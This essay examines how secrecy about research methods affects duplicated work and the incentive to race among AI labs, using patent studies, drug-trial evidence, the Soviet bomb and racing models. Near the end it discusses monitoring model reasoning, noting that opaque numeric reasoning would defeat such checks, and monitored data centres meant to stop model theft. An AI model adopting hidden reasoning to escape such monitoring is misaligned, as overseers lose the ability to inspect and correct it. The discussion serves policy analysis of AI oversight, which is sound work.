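With a fixed research budget, secrecy would therefore mean about 23% fewer successful drugs. The total loss, including the effect on the safe project, is 12% to 13% of what the two companies would earn together if they shared everything. Nearly all of this loss comes from work on known dead ends. Akcigit and Liu caution that giving up early would matter more if they also counted the effect on patients, who wait longer for the drug.

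The loss hardly depends on how much a company gains by keeping quiet. When the safe project brings in just $1 more than it costs, the loss is still 12%, because even $1 is enough reason not to warn a rival. An AI lab that announces a failed training method likewise gains nothing and saves its competitors money.

These figures come from a model with rough assumptions about drug companies, so AI labs could lose more or less than the figures suggest. The model assumes that every success becomes public, usually through a patent, but AI labs also hide many of their successes, which adds duplication. There are also more than two frontier labs, so several can repeat the same failure. On the other hand, the model leaves out researchers who change employers and bring their knowledge of dead ends with them, which reduces duplication.

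Outsiders can't easily observe duplicated research. Counting the cases in which two teams announce the same discovery would understate it, as *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) points out, though not necessarily by much.

Akcigit and Liu also work out a scheme in which a company that reports a dead end receives a payment from its rival through a neutral third party. With the right prices, both companies would report their failures immediately. Akcigit and Liu don't claim the scheme is practical, and it requires the company to prove that the failure is real. For a training method, that would probably mean handing over code and detailed results.

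### The leader and the followers

The waits given so far are for the first lab to succeed, and the other labs in the example wait much longer. If nobody shares or leaks anything, the first lab finds the answer after 4.5 months on average. The other three take an average of 12.5 months, and the slowest of them takes 16.5. If the labs shared their results, all four would know after three months. Secrecy therefore delays the leader by a month and a half and the average follower by nine and a half months.

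If the leader announces a product that reveals enough to rule out half of each follower's remaining approaches, the followers need a little over four more months instead of eight.

On a single problem, then, secrecy mostly affects the followers, and the best model available to the public improves almost as quickly as it would without secrecy. Secrecy slows that model's progress more over a series of problems. Suppose there are ten problems, each with its own twenty approaches, and a lab must solve each problem before starting the next. Labs that share everything finish all ten in 30 months. If successes leak immediately but failures stay secret, they take 45 months.

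If nothing leaks, even the fastest lab takes about 86 months, because each lab has to solve all ten problems by itself. One of the four usually gets lucky on a given problem, but the same lab rarely gets lucky on all ten. The leader at any moment has gained from keeping its own work secret but has learned nothing from the other three.

The figure for AI is probably closer to 45 months than to 86, because successful methods leak fairly quickly and failures don't. Labs can also work on many problems in any order, so missing one method holds them back less. But secrecy could still have a substantial effect on the frontier in the long run, even if the delay on one problem is small.

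### Merging the labs into one project

Merging labs would end duplication between them, an option that Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers for the West. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) A merged project would have no domestic rivals to hide anything from, and could cut the average wait in the example from 4.5 months to 3.

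It would also have all the labs' compute, which would be a benefit even if the labs had no secrets. Mertens and colleagues estimate that a model trained with four times the compute would score about 62% on a test where it would otherwise have scored 50%.

However, Forethought expects a merged project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative. A little bureaucracy would be enough to cancel the gain from sharing. If each test took six weeks instead of a month, the merged project would need 4.5 months, the same as four secretive labs. It would do even worse if its managers refused to fund the half of the list they found implausible, because the answer would be in that half 50% of the time. Some readers who replied to Forethought thought that centralisation would slow research considerably, or that the project's management would matter more than its compute.

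None of these people had much evidence. The wartime bomb programme is an imperfect example because it did not replace competing companies that were already making fast progress.

The effect on rivalry with China is even less certain. A larger American lead could make the race less intense, because the US could slow down later and still be ahead. But Forethought points out that China might respond by merging its own labs, and might do so more efficiently. To see what would happen to the lead in the example, suppose the US has four labs and China two, all working in secret at the same speed.

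| | First American discovery | First Chinese discovery | Average American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody merges | 4.5 months | 7.2 months | 2.7 months |
| Only the US merges | 3.0 months | 7.2 months | 4.2 months |
| Both merge | 3.0 months | 5.5 months | 2.5 months |

If both countries merge their labs, then even with no extra spending, both make the discovery sooner and the American lead shrinks slightly. Neither country gains time to be careful. China might also spend more in response, which would shorten the lead further.

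A single merged project might be easier to guard than several separate ones, but China would have more reason to steal from it, and a successful thief could get all the labs' methods at once. Forethought also says China might try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing might be politically hard, however large its lead.

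Forethought concludes that the overall effect of a merger is very unclear and probably bad, mainly because a single project would concentrate a great deal of power, with no competitor able to expose its misconduct or offer the public an alternative. It seems reasonable to give this concern more weight than duplicated research, because the time saved by ending duplication is uncertain and could easily disappear, while the loss of competitors would be hard to reverse.

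A project shared between governments might avoid prompting a rival programme to speed up. Forethought explored this idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which it describes as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. If all six labs in the example joined such a project, they would find the answer in 2.2 months on average. That is only 0.8 months sooner than the merged American labs would, so the case for including China would depend mainly on ending the rivalry.

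## What happened in other fields when secrecy rose or fell

The delays in the previous section come from worked examples and economic models. Nobody has measured them in AI, where labs became secretive gradually while almost everything else about the industry was changing. In other fields, a new law or a war has sometimes suddenly changed how much inventors could conceal, and economists have compared the inventors affected with those who weren't. Some of their results concern how soon people build on an invention or how much work is repeated, while others show only what companies spent.

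### How soon others build on an invention

Before late 2000, inventors could keep a US patent application secret until the Patent Office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. Failed applications stayed secret for good. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 made the office publish most applications 18 months after filing. The European Patent Office had done this since it opened in 1977.

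Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, used the difference between the two systems to measure the effect of publication. They collected 316,563 US patents filed between 1998 and 2003 whose owners had also applied for European patents on the same inventions. The law changed when the US application was published but not when its European counterpart was, so the European counterpart shows roughly what would have happened without the law. They then counted citations, which are references in later patents to earlier inventions that they resemble or build on.

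After the law took effect, US patents gained 5.7% more citations than their twins in the first five years after disclosure and 14.7% more in the first ten. The wait for the first few citations fell by 25% to 29%. Before the law, a typical US patent waited 30 to 33 months after filing for its first citation, so citations came roughly eight or nine months sooner.

Publication had moved earlier by more than that, by about two years according to the 2022 paper and about a year and a half according to the journal version by Hegde and colleagues (2023). Each month of earlier disclosure therefore brought follow-on invention forward by only a third to a half of a month. Part of that gain is mechanical, because nobody can cite a document before the office publishes it.

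On the other hand, the comparison with Europe probably understates the value of disclosure. Anyone willing to search European records could already read about these inventions after 18 months, so the study measures only the added benefit of publishing them in America. The effect was larger when Hegde and colleagues used Japanese twins, which fewer foreign inventors could read. The wait for a first citation then fell by 37%, against 20% in a matching comparison with Europe.

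In *Patents and knowledge diffusion*, Baruffaldi and Simeth compared patents from just before and just after the same law took effect. They also found that citations increased.

The Second World War provides a test of increased secrecy. In July 1940 Congress allowed the Patent Office to order an applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm national defence. The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber, and lifted nearly all the remaining ones on 30 November 1945. While an order lasted, the inventor could not get the patent or show the invention to anyone without permission. Penalties for violating an order included up to two years in prison.

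*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) compares patents kept secret for a long time with patents kept secret only briefly, measuring each group against open patents of the same age and type. Simply comparing secret patents with open ones would have been misleading, because officials had picked out the important inventions for secrecy. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as others from the same field and year. A secrecy order on an application from 1940 or 1941 typically delayed the patent by two and a half years, while an order on an application from 1945 hardly delayed it.

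Among companies without wartime government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive at least one citation than those from 1940. The difference came from citations in patents that other inventors filed three or four years later, and then it faded. Gross describes this as a "lost generation" of follow-on invention. Other inventors seem to have started building on the secret ideas late, but they did not ignore them permanently.

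Secrecy had no measurable effect on citations to the patents of companies that did have government research contracts. These companies could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. That may explain the difference from companies without contracts, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

American patents only began to list citations in February 1947, so the study misses follow-on inventions that received patents during the war. Gross partly addressed this by tracking new technical words in patent titles. Words that first appeared in secret patents from early in the war caught on less than those from later secret patents, which fits the citation results.

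### Whether disclosure reduces repeated work

More citations show that people used an invention, but they don't show that anyone avoided repeating it. Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2019) looked for repetition directly in *Early disclosure law reduces duplication in the US and European patent systems*. When two companies apply to patent the same invention, the examiner often finds the first company's patent and rejects the second company's claim as old or obvious. Lück and colleagues counted how often each patent blocked someone else's claim this way, using 4.4 million letters from American examiners and the search reports of European ones.

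One study compared 17,382 patents without foreign counterparts from the month before and the month after the 1999 law took effect. The later patents blocked about 10% to 13% fewer American claims and 5% to 10% fewer European ones. A comparison of European twins also showed a fall of about 10%. A third method, which measured only the extra effect on inventions without foreign applications, showed a fall of 3% to 4.5%.

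The law still let applicants keep an application secret until the office granted the patent if they gave up foreign protection, and about 7% of all applicants did so. Lück and colleagues matched these patents with similar ones from before the law and found no drop in blocked claims. This makes it more likely that publication, rather than another change that month, caused the drop in blocked claims among other patents. That drop was largest in computers and communications, and smaller in chemicals and drugs.

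But companies can duplicate research without having a claim blocked. A company might finish its research, read a rival's newly published application, and then file its own without the claim that would have been blocked. It would save some legal fees, but it would already have paid for the duplicated research.

Lück and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which greatly affects their estimates of the savings. If the law did not change research, it saved inventors, lawyers and examiners a few million hours of paperwork over about nine years. If it led companies to redirect 5% to 10% of North American and European research spending, which was $668 billion in 2010, the saving would be $33 billion to $67 billion a year. They say the true figure is surely below the upper estimate. Their study is good evidence that duplicated claims fell, but very weak evidence of how much money this saved.

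Hegde and colleagues tested for duplication by measuring how much each patent's technical categories overlapped with those of other companies' patents in the same field from 19 to 36 months later. After the law, the overlap between very similar patents fell by 2.1%, while the overlap between moderately related ones rose by 12%. This is what one would expect if inventors avoided repeating others' work and borrowed more from less closely related work.

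The 2.1% effect is small, and it disappeared when Hegde and colleagues compared the patents' text instead of their categories. They suspect the text measure is too crude. They also found that applicants abandoned up to 5% fewer applications, which suggests fewer failed attempts to patent what someone else had already invented. However, they could not use European twins for this test, so it is harder to rule out other causes, such as the end of the dot-com boom.

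Patents reveal little about failed research, which is probably the larger source of waste in AI. Drug trials are a better guide because companies must publicly register trials on people and usually announce when they abandon a drug. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed 10,637 drug projects between 1997 and 2014, all of which had reached phase II, the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. He measured how often a company stopped a project in the six months after a competitor's drug failed.

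| The competitor's failed drug | Change in the chance that a company stops its own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological target | +109% |
| Different disease, same target | +17% |
| Same disease, different target | No significant change |

A competitor's failure improves a company's sales prospects, but it is also evidence against any scientific idea the two companies share. The table shows that this evidence usually mattered more. Companies became more likely to continue after a competitor failed with a different target, but only when they had few other competitors.

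In spring 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacodastat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug that worked in the same way, citing Incyte's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of a similar drug, which it had obtained by buying another company for $1.25 billion. If Incyte had kept its result secret, patients and researchers would probably have spent longer on those trials.

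Krieger estimates that without this kind of learning, companies would have spent 1,683 more quarters on phase II projects, an increase of 3.7%. The time saved averages only about two weeks per project. He also estimates that companies redirected research worth more than $2 billion.

This is much less than the loss in Akcigit and Liu's model of hidden dead ends, where secrecy led to 23% fewer successful drugs for the same money. The two figures don't really conflict, because the model describes two companies working on the same risky idea, while Krieger's average includes many projects that never had a close competitor fail. Companies stopped 2,550 projects, only 463 of them within six months of the failure of a drug with the same target.

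Krieger can't tell whether the companies were right to stop. Some of the abandoned drugs might have worked, in which case a competitor's failure misled their developers. Both companies may also have learned at about the same time, from their own trials, that a shared idea was bad. Krieger checked this by looking only at projects in their first year or two, most of which wouldn't have finished a trial yet, and got similar results.

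Disclosing failures helps companies abandon a bad idea sooner, but it may also create a different kind of waste by encouraging too many companies to try the same idea. If companies know that they will learn from each other's trials, a risky project becomes more attractive when several competitors are testing the same idea. Krieger found that projects with many such competitors were 24% more likely to end at any given point in phase II, which suggests that companies had started weaker projects.

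### Why research spending is a poor measure of waste

If sharing prevents duplication, companies can learn the same amount for less money, so a fall in research spending might reflect less waste. The best-known example of sharing is Sematech, a research consortium that 14 leading American chip makers formed in 1987 because they were losing market share. The US government contributed $100 million a year.

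Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two ideas about what Sematech did. If it committed its members to research that benefits the whole industry, which they would otherwise have neglected, their total research spending should have risen. If it let them share research that each would otherwise have done separately, their spending should have fallen. Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chip companies and found that membership reduced research spending by about 9%.

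The fall fits the second idea, but there are several other ways to explain it:

- The government's money may have replaced money that members would have spent themselves.
- Members may have done less research in the hope that others in the consortium would do it for them.
- Irwin and Klenow measured research spending as a share of sales, so the ratio would also have fallen if members' sales had grown faster than their research budgets.
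- Members were leading companies that chose to join, and their spending might have changed differently from other companies' anyway.

*SEMATECH Revisited*, published by the US National Academies, describes the effect as small and only marginally significant, and says the study has conceptual, empirical and statistical problems. A larger gap in the evidence is that lower spending doesn't show how much the members discovered. A 9% cut could mean that they learned as much as before for less money, or only that they did less research.

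The 1999 patent law had the opposite effect on spending. It brought publication forward by more in fields where the Patent Office was slow. Companies whose fields' patents were sped up by about 16 months more than others' spent about 4% more on research after the law. Hegde and colleagues calculate that raising the American tax credit for research from 20% to 26% would have had a similar effect. The result gives little support to 26 Nobel laureates who warned the Senate before the law passed that early publication would harm inventors and slow the flow of inventions.

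Hegde and colleagues think spending rose because access to others' work made research more productive. Spending rose most in fields where technology moves quickly and in fields where more applicants used the secrecy exception. But the sample of companies was too small for very fine comparisons, and a bigger research budget can contain more or less duplication than a smaller one.

When duplication falls, spending can therefore fall, as it may have at Sematech, or rise, as it did after the patent law. Neither change measures the amount of waste.

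Companies that received many wartime secrecy orders in a field were less likely to patent in it afterwards, at least until 1960. The effect was strongest for small companies and those without government contracts. It is unclear whether the companies abandoned the research or continued it and stopped applying for patents.

Gross also searched Du Pont's product catalogues for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none from secret patents did in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. This is a clear sign of a commercial delay, at least at one company, but the secrecy orders had restricted sales as well as disclosure.

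### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet bomb is the most famous case of informed reproduction. Historians know an unusual amount about what the Soviets learned from the Americans and how, though the case isn't a natural experiment because there was only one Soviet programme.

The American bombs showed in August 1945 that atomic weapons worked, and Stalin made a Soviet bomb an urgent priority that month. On 11 August, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Americans released the Smyth Report, an official history that revealed a good deal about how they had built the bomb. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on histories of both programmes and on decrypted Soviet cables, the Soviets used the report as a general guide to separating the types of uranium, a list of the problems they would have to solve, and a textbook for thousands of engineers new to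 the subject.

The report also helped them avoid dead ends, because it hinted at which approaches might work, and the ones it left out were probably not worth trying. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, cared most about protecting the advanced technical details, but his critics thought that even an outline of the programme would save the Soviets a lot of time. The historian Michael Gordin, quoted in the essay, considers the critics "more right than wrong".

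Spies supplied many of the details that the report omitted. They passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including methods for enriching uranium and designs for the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They also delivered tiny samples of uranium and part of a bomb's trigger. Most importantly, two spies separately provided the design of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Having two sources reassured the Soviet scientists that the design was not an American intelligence trick. This mattered to them because their leaders expected to be executed if the first test failed.

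The design was especially valuable because the Western allies had bought up most of the world's best uranium ore. The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of enriched uranium into another, but it would have taken the Soviets longer to enrich enough uranium from the poorer ore that was left. Although they could make plutonium from that ore, a plutonium bomb needs a much more complicated design, in which explosives squeeze the metal from all sides. By copying that design, they could build a bomb from the material they had.

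The Soviet Union tested its copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949, four years after it began its full-scale effort. The Americans had needed less than three years. The Soviets took longer, even with a proven design, largely because they still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium.

Without spies, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years of 1949, according to the essay. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), suggested 1951 or 1952. If he is right, espionage saved two or three years out of six or seven. The Soviets tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in September 1951, which supports the earlier date, although by then they had learned a lot from building their copy of the American bomb.

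These estimates describe something that didn't happen, and they cover only espionage. Nobody can say how much longer the work would have taken if the Americans had also kept the Smyth Report secret, or if nobody had known that a bomb was possible.

### How much of this applies to AI

The table separates the results by what they measure. "Speed" means how soon others make progress after an invention, and "waste" means work that someone repeats unnecessarily.

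| Result | What it is evidence about | Likely effect in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patent publication brought citations 25–29% sooner | Speed | Smaller, because methods leak in more ways |
| Long wartime secrecy delayed follow-on inventions | Speed | Smaller, for the same reason |
| Espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by two or three years | Speed | Depends on how scarce compute is |
| Earlier patent publication cut blocked claims by about 3–13% | Waste | Uncertain, because labs rarely patent their methods |
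| Public failures cut phase II drug work by almost 4% | Waste | Possibly larger, because labs hide most failures |
| Sematech members cut research spending by 9% | Perhaps waste | Uncertain |
| Earlier patent publication raised research spending by 4% | Neither | Doubtful without patent protection |
| Secret inventions reached Du Pont's catalogues late | Neither | Little, because labs can sell models with secret recipes |

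AI moves much faster than any of these fields. The patent law shortened the period of secrecy from about three and a half years to a year and a half. Rivals usually match a leading AI model within about six months, so a rule that made labs publish their methods after 18 months would not prevent much duplication. If immediate publication shortened the wait by the same proportion as the patent law did, a lag of four to six months would fall by one to two months. This estimate is rough because much of an AI lab's lag is time spent on training and testing.

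Another important difference is that the 1999 law gave inventors some protection in exchange for early publication. Once the patent office granted a patent, the owner could claim royalties from competitors who had used the invention between the application's publication and the grant. A lab that published a training recipe would normally get nothing in return. The 4% rise in research spending may have depended on this protection, so it is poor evidence that AI labs would spend more if they had to publish.

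The effect on duplication could still be at least as large. An AI lab that reads a competitor's unpatented recipe can usually use it without a licence, so it has even less reason to continue its own search.

Methods have more ways to leak between AI labs than between patent holders and their rivals, and the older studies suggest that disclosure matters less when information can spread in other ways. Wartime secrecy had no visible effect on citations to contractors' inventions, and American patent publication had less effect when inventors could already read a European version. Publishing successful methods would therefore probably shorten the time AI rivals need by a smaller proportion than patent publication did for patent holders' rivals.

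Failures leak less than successes, so Krieger's study is the most relevant one for repeated dead ends, but AI experiments are harder to interpret than drug trials. A phase II trial tests a specific drug on a specific disease under rules that other companies understand. A training method may fail only because of a bug or too little compute, so a rival might reasonably try it again.

A lab might also ignore some of its rivals' failures. Krieger found that companies with drugs in phase III, the final and largest stage of trials, did not react when a competitor failed in phase II. They already had better evidence from their own tests. Similarly, a lab that had made a method work in a large model would learn little from a rival's failure with a small one.

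Compute plays a role in AI similar to that of uranium and plutonium in the bomb programme. A lab that obtains a complete recipe still needs the chips to use it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that stealing ideas will matter less if progress comes mainly from making existing kinds of models larger. It adds that spies could pass on useful engineering details but would struggle to pass on good judgement about which research to try.

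A shortage of compute can make a stolen training method more valuable, even while it delays the lab that stole it, because a better method can let the lab do more with the chips it has. Similarly, knowing the right design for a plutonium bomb let the Soviets use ore that would have been a poor basis for a uranium bomb.

The shortage also makes repeating dead ends more wasteful. Labs seem to spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, so learning about rivals' failures might save them more than the 3.7% that Krieger estimated for drug companies. But a lab would have to do much of that other work even if its rivals published every failure.

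## How secrecy about methods changes the incentive to race

A lab's research budget depends partly on how much it expects a discovery to be worth, and a discovery is worth more while rivals can't use it. Keeping methods secret therefore gives labs a reason to spend more. Secrecy also prevents labs from learning from each other's results, which makes each discovery more expensive and can either raise or lower spending. It slows progress when budgets are fixed, but might speed it up when labs can change their budgets.

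### A patent race in symbols

Economists usually study this with patent races, models in which firms spend money to be first and the first takes most of the reward. The standard version comes from Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*. Each of n firms pays a sum x at the start. This buys an arrival rate h(x), the chance per year of making the discovery, so a firm with a rate of 0.5 needs two years on average. The first firm to succeed wins a prize worth V and the others get nothing. If a is the rivals' combined arrival rate and r is the yearly discount rate, a firm's expected profit (slightly simplified) is

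V × h(x) / (a + h(x) + r) − x

The fraction is the firm's chance of winning, reduced a little because a later prize is worth less.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation that kept Loury's title, changed one assumption. Their firms pay x every year until somebody wins, as well as a fixed entry cost F. Expected profit becomes

(V × h(x) − x) / (a + h(x) + r) − F

The table applies both formulas to an invented example. The prize is $100 million, the discount rate is 10% a year, and a lab has to spend four times as much to work twice as fast. (In symbols, h(x) is 0.1√x, with x in millions of dollars.)

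| Number of labs | Each lab pays once | Average wait | Each lab pays yearly | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $12.3 million | 17 months | $12.9 million a year | 17 months |
| 3 | $10.5 million | 12 months | $16.7 million a year | 10 months |
| 4 | $8.9 million | 10 months | $18.7 million a year | 7 months |

When labs have to pay for research in advance, a new rival makes each of them spend less, because their chance of winning falls. If they pay yearly instead, each spends more, because the race will probably end sooner and a faster pace therefore costs less in total. In both cases, the first discovery comes earlier when there are more labs.

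Loury also proved that the firms overspend. The three labs that pay only once would spend about $7 million in total and wait 26 months if they agreed on budgets that maximised their joint profit. When they race, they spend $32 million to get the method a little over a year sooner. Each lab counts its higher chance of winning as a gain and ignores the matching loss to its rivals. Loury found that this also leads too many firms to enter the race.

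AI labs resemble both versions, because they commit to data centres years ahead but can cancel an experiment at any time. They differ from both mainly in the prize. A lab that finds a secret method second may still use it, so the winner gets a head start rather than a monopoly. Secrecy lengthens that head start, which increases V in these formulas. If leaks halved the prize in the example, each of three labs would spend about $5 million instead of $10.5 million, and the wait would grow from 12 months to about 18.

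### What copying does to research spending

Kenneth Arrow's classic 1962 argument was that a firm will spend too little on finding ideas because it can't collect the full value of an idea that others can copy. Michael Spence added in 1984 that copying makes research cheaper for the industry, since every firm can use the same discovery.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) lists several reasons to do research even when rivals can copy the results. Copying takes time, so the inventor is briefly ahead. The inventor may also own something that the idea makes more valuable, as when a mining company invents a way to reach its own ore. Good researchers like to publish, so a lab that lets them publish can hire them more easily. A leader whose methods spread quickly may innovate more often, because it has to keep restoring its lead.

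Another reason on Bostrom's list comes from Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who argued in 1989 that a firm has to do its own research to be able to understand and use other people's, an ability they called absorptive capacity. More openness can therefore raise a follower's spending, because its researchers have more to absorb.

*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) measured two opposing effects of research at ordinary American companies. One company's research helps others that use similar technology, but harms those that sell competing products by taking their customers. The study separated these effects by comparing companies with similar technology to companies in similar markets, and used changes in tax incentives to identify cause and effect. The help was much larger than the harm, and research was worth at least twice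 as much to society as to the company that paid for it. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of social to private value had risen from about three to about four.

So most companies seem to do too little research, while the firms in Loury's model do too much. These conclusions can both be right, because Loury's firms learn nothing from each other and compete for a fixed prize. Secrecy moves an industry towards his model because labs help each other less but can take each other's customers just as easily. The estimates also leave out catastrophic accidents, which would count against faster AI research however much companies learned from it.

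### Competition and quality in structural biology

A race can lower the quality of work as well as cost money. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A scientist who spends longer on a project gets a better result but may lose the credit to someone faster. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so Hill and Stein expected those projects to be the most rushed.

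Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures with objective measures of each structure's quality, to study how competition affects research. More promising proteins attracted more competition, and scientists finished their structures faster but at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs put less emphasis on publishing first, which suggests that the race for credit caused at least part of it. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the poor structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

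These scientists raced even though they made their finished structures public, because they could still win by finishing first. To remove that reward, scientists would have to share their results during the work.

### Gan's model of racing labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that race for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's business. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. A larger share gets the lab to the end of the period sooner, but leaves less time for safety research and so raises the risk of catastrophe.

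Gan asks how much safer a month's delay must make the world before a lab will accept it. He calls this the hurdle. In his main example there are three labs (N = 3), and money loses 0.25% of its value each month (r). Suppose one lab considers finishing a month later:

- It loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because the payoff comes later.
- It loses another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. This is κ(N−1)π/N, where κ measures how much a month's head start matters (0.075) and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain (half).
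- Its delay makes only its own research safer, and its own research accounts for only a third of the total danger.

The lab loses 2.75% and gets a third of the safety benefit that it would get if everyone waited. It therefore delays only if a month's wait by all three labs would cut the danger by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. The general formula for this hurdle is Nr + κ(N−1)π. (The percentages refer to cumulative hazard. A cut of 8.3% would raise a 25% chance of survival to about 27%.)

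Under a common rule, all three labs wait together. No lab's odds of winning change and each lab gets the full safety benefit, so the hurdle is just r, or 0.25%.

| Situation | Hurdle | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving first | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
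| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 8.3% rests on an assumption, not a measurement. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research and chose κ to match. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which based them on its own judgement. The prize's share is also an assumption.

The result depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the racing hurdle is only 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a fast takeoff, so they aren't directly comparable. But if the chance is below about 12%, his model can't reproduce labs that spend half their compute on research, because they would race harder than that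 even without a prize.

The near-halt under a common rule also seems too extreme to take literally. Labs in the model earn nothing from customers until the takeoff ends, so they lose very little by leaving their products unimproved for years, whereas a real lab would have to consider its revenue.

### Publication in the same model

Gan then supposes that every lab publishes its capability findings completely and at once. The labs now work from one shared frontier, so a lab that does more research moves everyone forward by the same amount. It can't get ahead, so working faster no longer helps it win the prize. Its research also increases the shared danger in the same proportion as it brings forward everyone's finish, so it has no reason to discount that danger. The hurdle falls from 8.3% to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule, although nobody has ordered the labs to slow down.

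Gan describes three ways real publication would fall short of this. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start until it publishes. A lab that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up that research. Foreign rivals can also read the published findings, which the model leaves out.

Even a short delay in publishing could matter a great deal. In Gan's example, at full speed, the second half of the progress in capability takes only the last three months. Under a six-month embargo like the one Google DeepMind reportedly adopted, a lab could finish the race before its rivals read about any of that work.

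Gan's result shows what would happen if publication put all labs at a shared frontier. Publishing every method would not be enough to do that, because labs could still race to build data centres.

Partial publication could still help, because methods that spread faster would plausibly make a head start less decisive. If a head start counted for half as much, the racing labs in the example would put 8% of their compute into research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. Gan doesn't present this as a model of partial openness.

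### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the President. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor and an oversight committee on its board. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of AI development.

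Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by going faster. It could reduce risk by making labs do more safety work, but they would cancel part of the benefit by putting all their remaining compute into capability research. If all three labs raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety effort under a common rule.

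The accord does not require labs to disclose their methods or even their audit results, so a secret method remains as valuable as before. An auditor who sees a lab's research and keeps it confidential may detect dangerous behaviour but does not help the lab's rivals catch up.

### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project wants governments to require something close to Gan's ideal case. Its proposal, total research transparency, is part of a plan for a US-China agreement. Frontier research would take place in monitored data centres. The algorithms, code and experiments would be public, while the trained parameters and much of the training data would stay inside. All outgoing data would pass through a connection limited to about a megabyte a second, to prevent anyone from smuggling out a whole model. Outsiders could buy compute in the same data centres and run their own experiments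 on the latest models.

The group argues that companies race to find better algorithms because these are their main protection against competitors. If everyone gets each algorithm as soon as it exists, it gives no company that protection, so companies lose that reason to race.

Opaque reasoning is one example of how secrecy can encourage racing. Today's reasoning models write out much of their thinking in words, which lets people check it for signs of trouble. A model that reasoned in long lists of numbers might be more capable, but nobody could read its thoughts. Many researchers would rather not build one, but each company has a reason to try because a rival might be trying in secret. Under total transparency, a company could see that no rival was making a serious attempt. If it built one anyway, it would lose the ability to monitor its own model in exchange for an advantage that its competitors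 would share immediately.

The group thinks confidential government audits would work less well. A company that had privately made progress on opaque reasoning would want to keep its advantage, and might try to persuade the auditors that the method was safer than it looked.

The example is fairly convincing for methods that only offer an advantage over competitors. It is less convincing for methods that would make AI much more useful or much cheaper, since companies might want those even if everyone had them. The claim that algorithms are a company's main protection is also doubtful. Mertens and colleagues attributed most of frontier models' performance to compute, so two labs with very different amounts of compute would stay unequal even if they published everything.

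The group admits that the plan has drawbacks. Secret projects could use the published algorithms outside the agreement. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them in public. The leading companies and much of the US government would probably object, because the plan would help their rivals. The group would address the first problem mainly by limiting how fast anyone discovers new algorithms, so that there is less to leak. The plan therefore doesn't rely on transparency alone to end the race.

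### The case for a secure lead

Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the last stage of AI development. If everyone has the same algorithms, he argues, developers will differ only in their compute and data, so more of them will be close to the front. A leader with many close rivals risks losing its lead if it slows down to be careful.

Suppose the leader has working AI but needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling it. It can do that work and still be first if its nearest rival is a year behind, but if the rival is one month behind, waiting means giving up the lead, perhaps to someone who will skip the tests. Bostrom makes the same point about safety measures that reduce performance. A developer far in front might accept a system that runs a hundred times slower when it is safe, but that system would lose a close race. The more developers there are, the more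 likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

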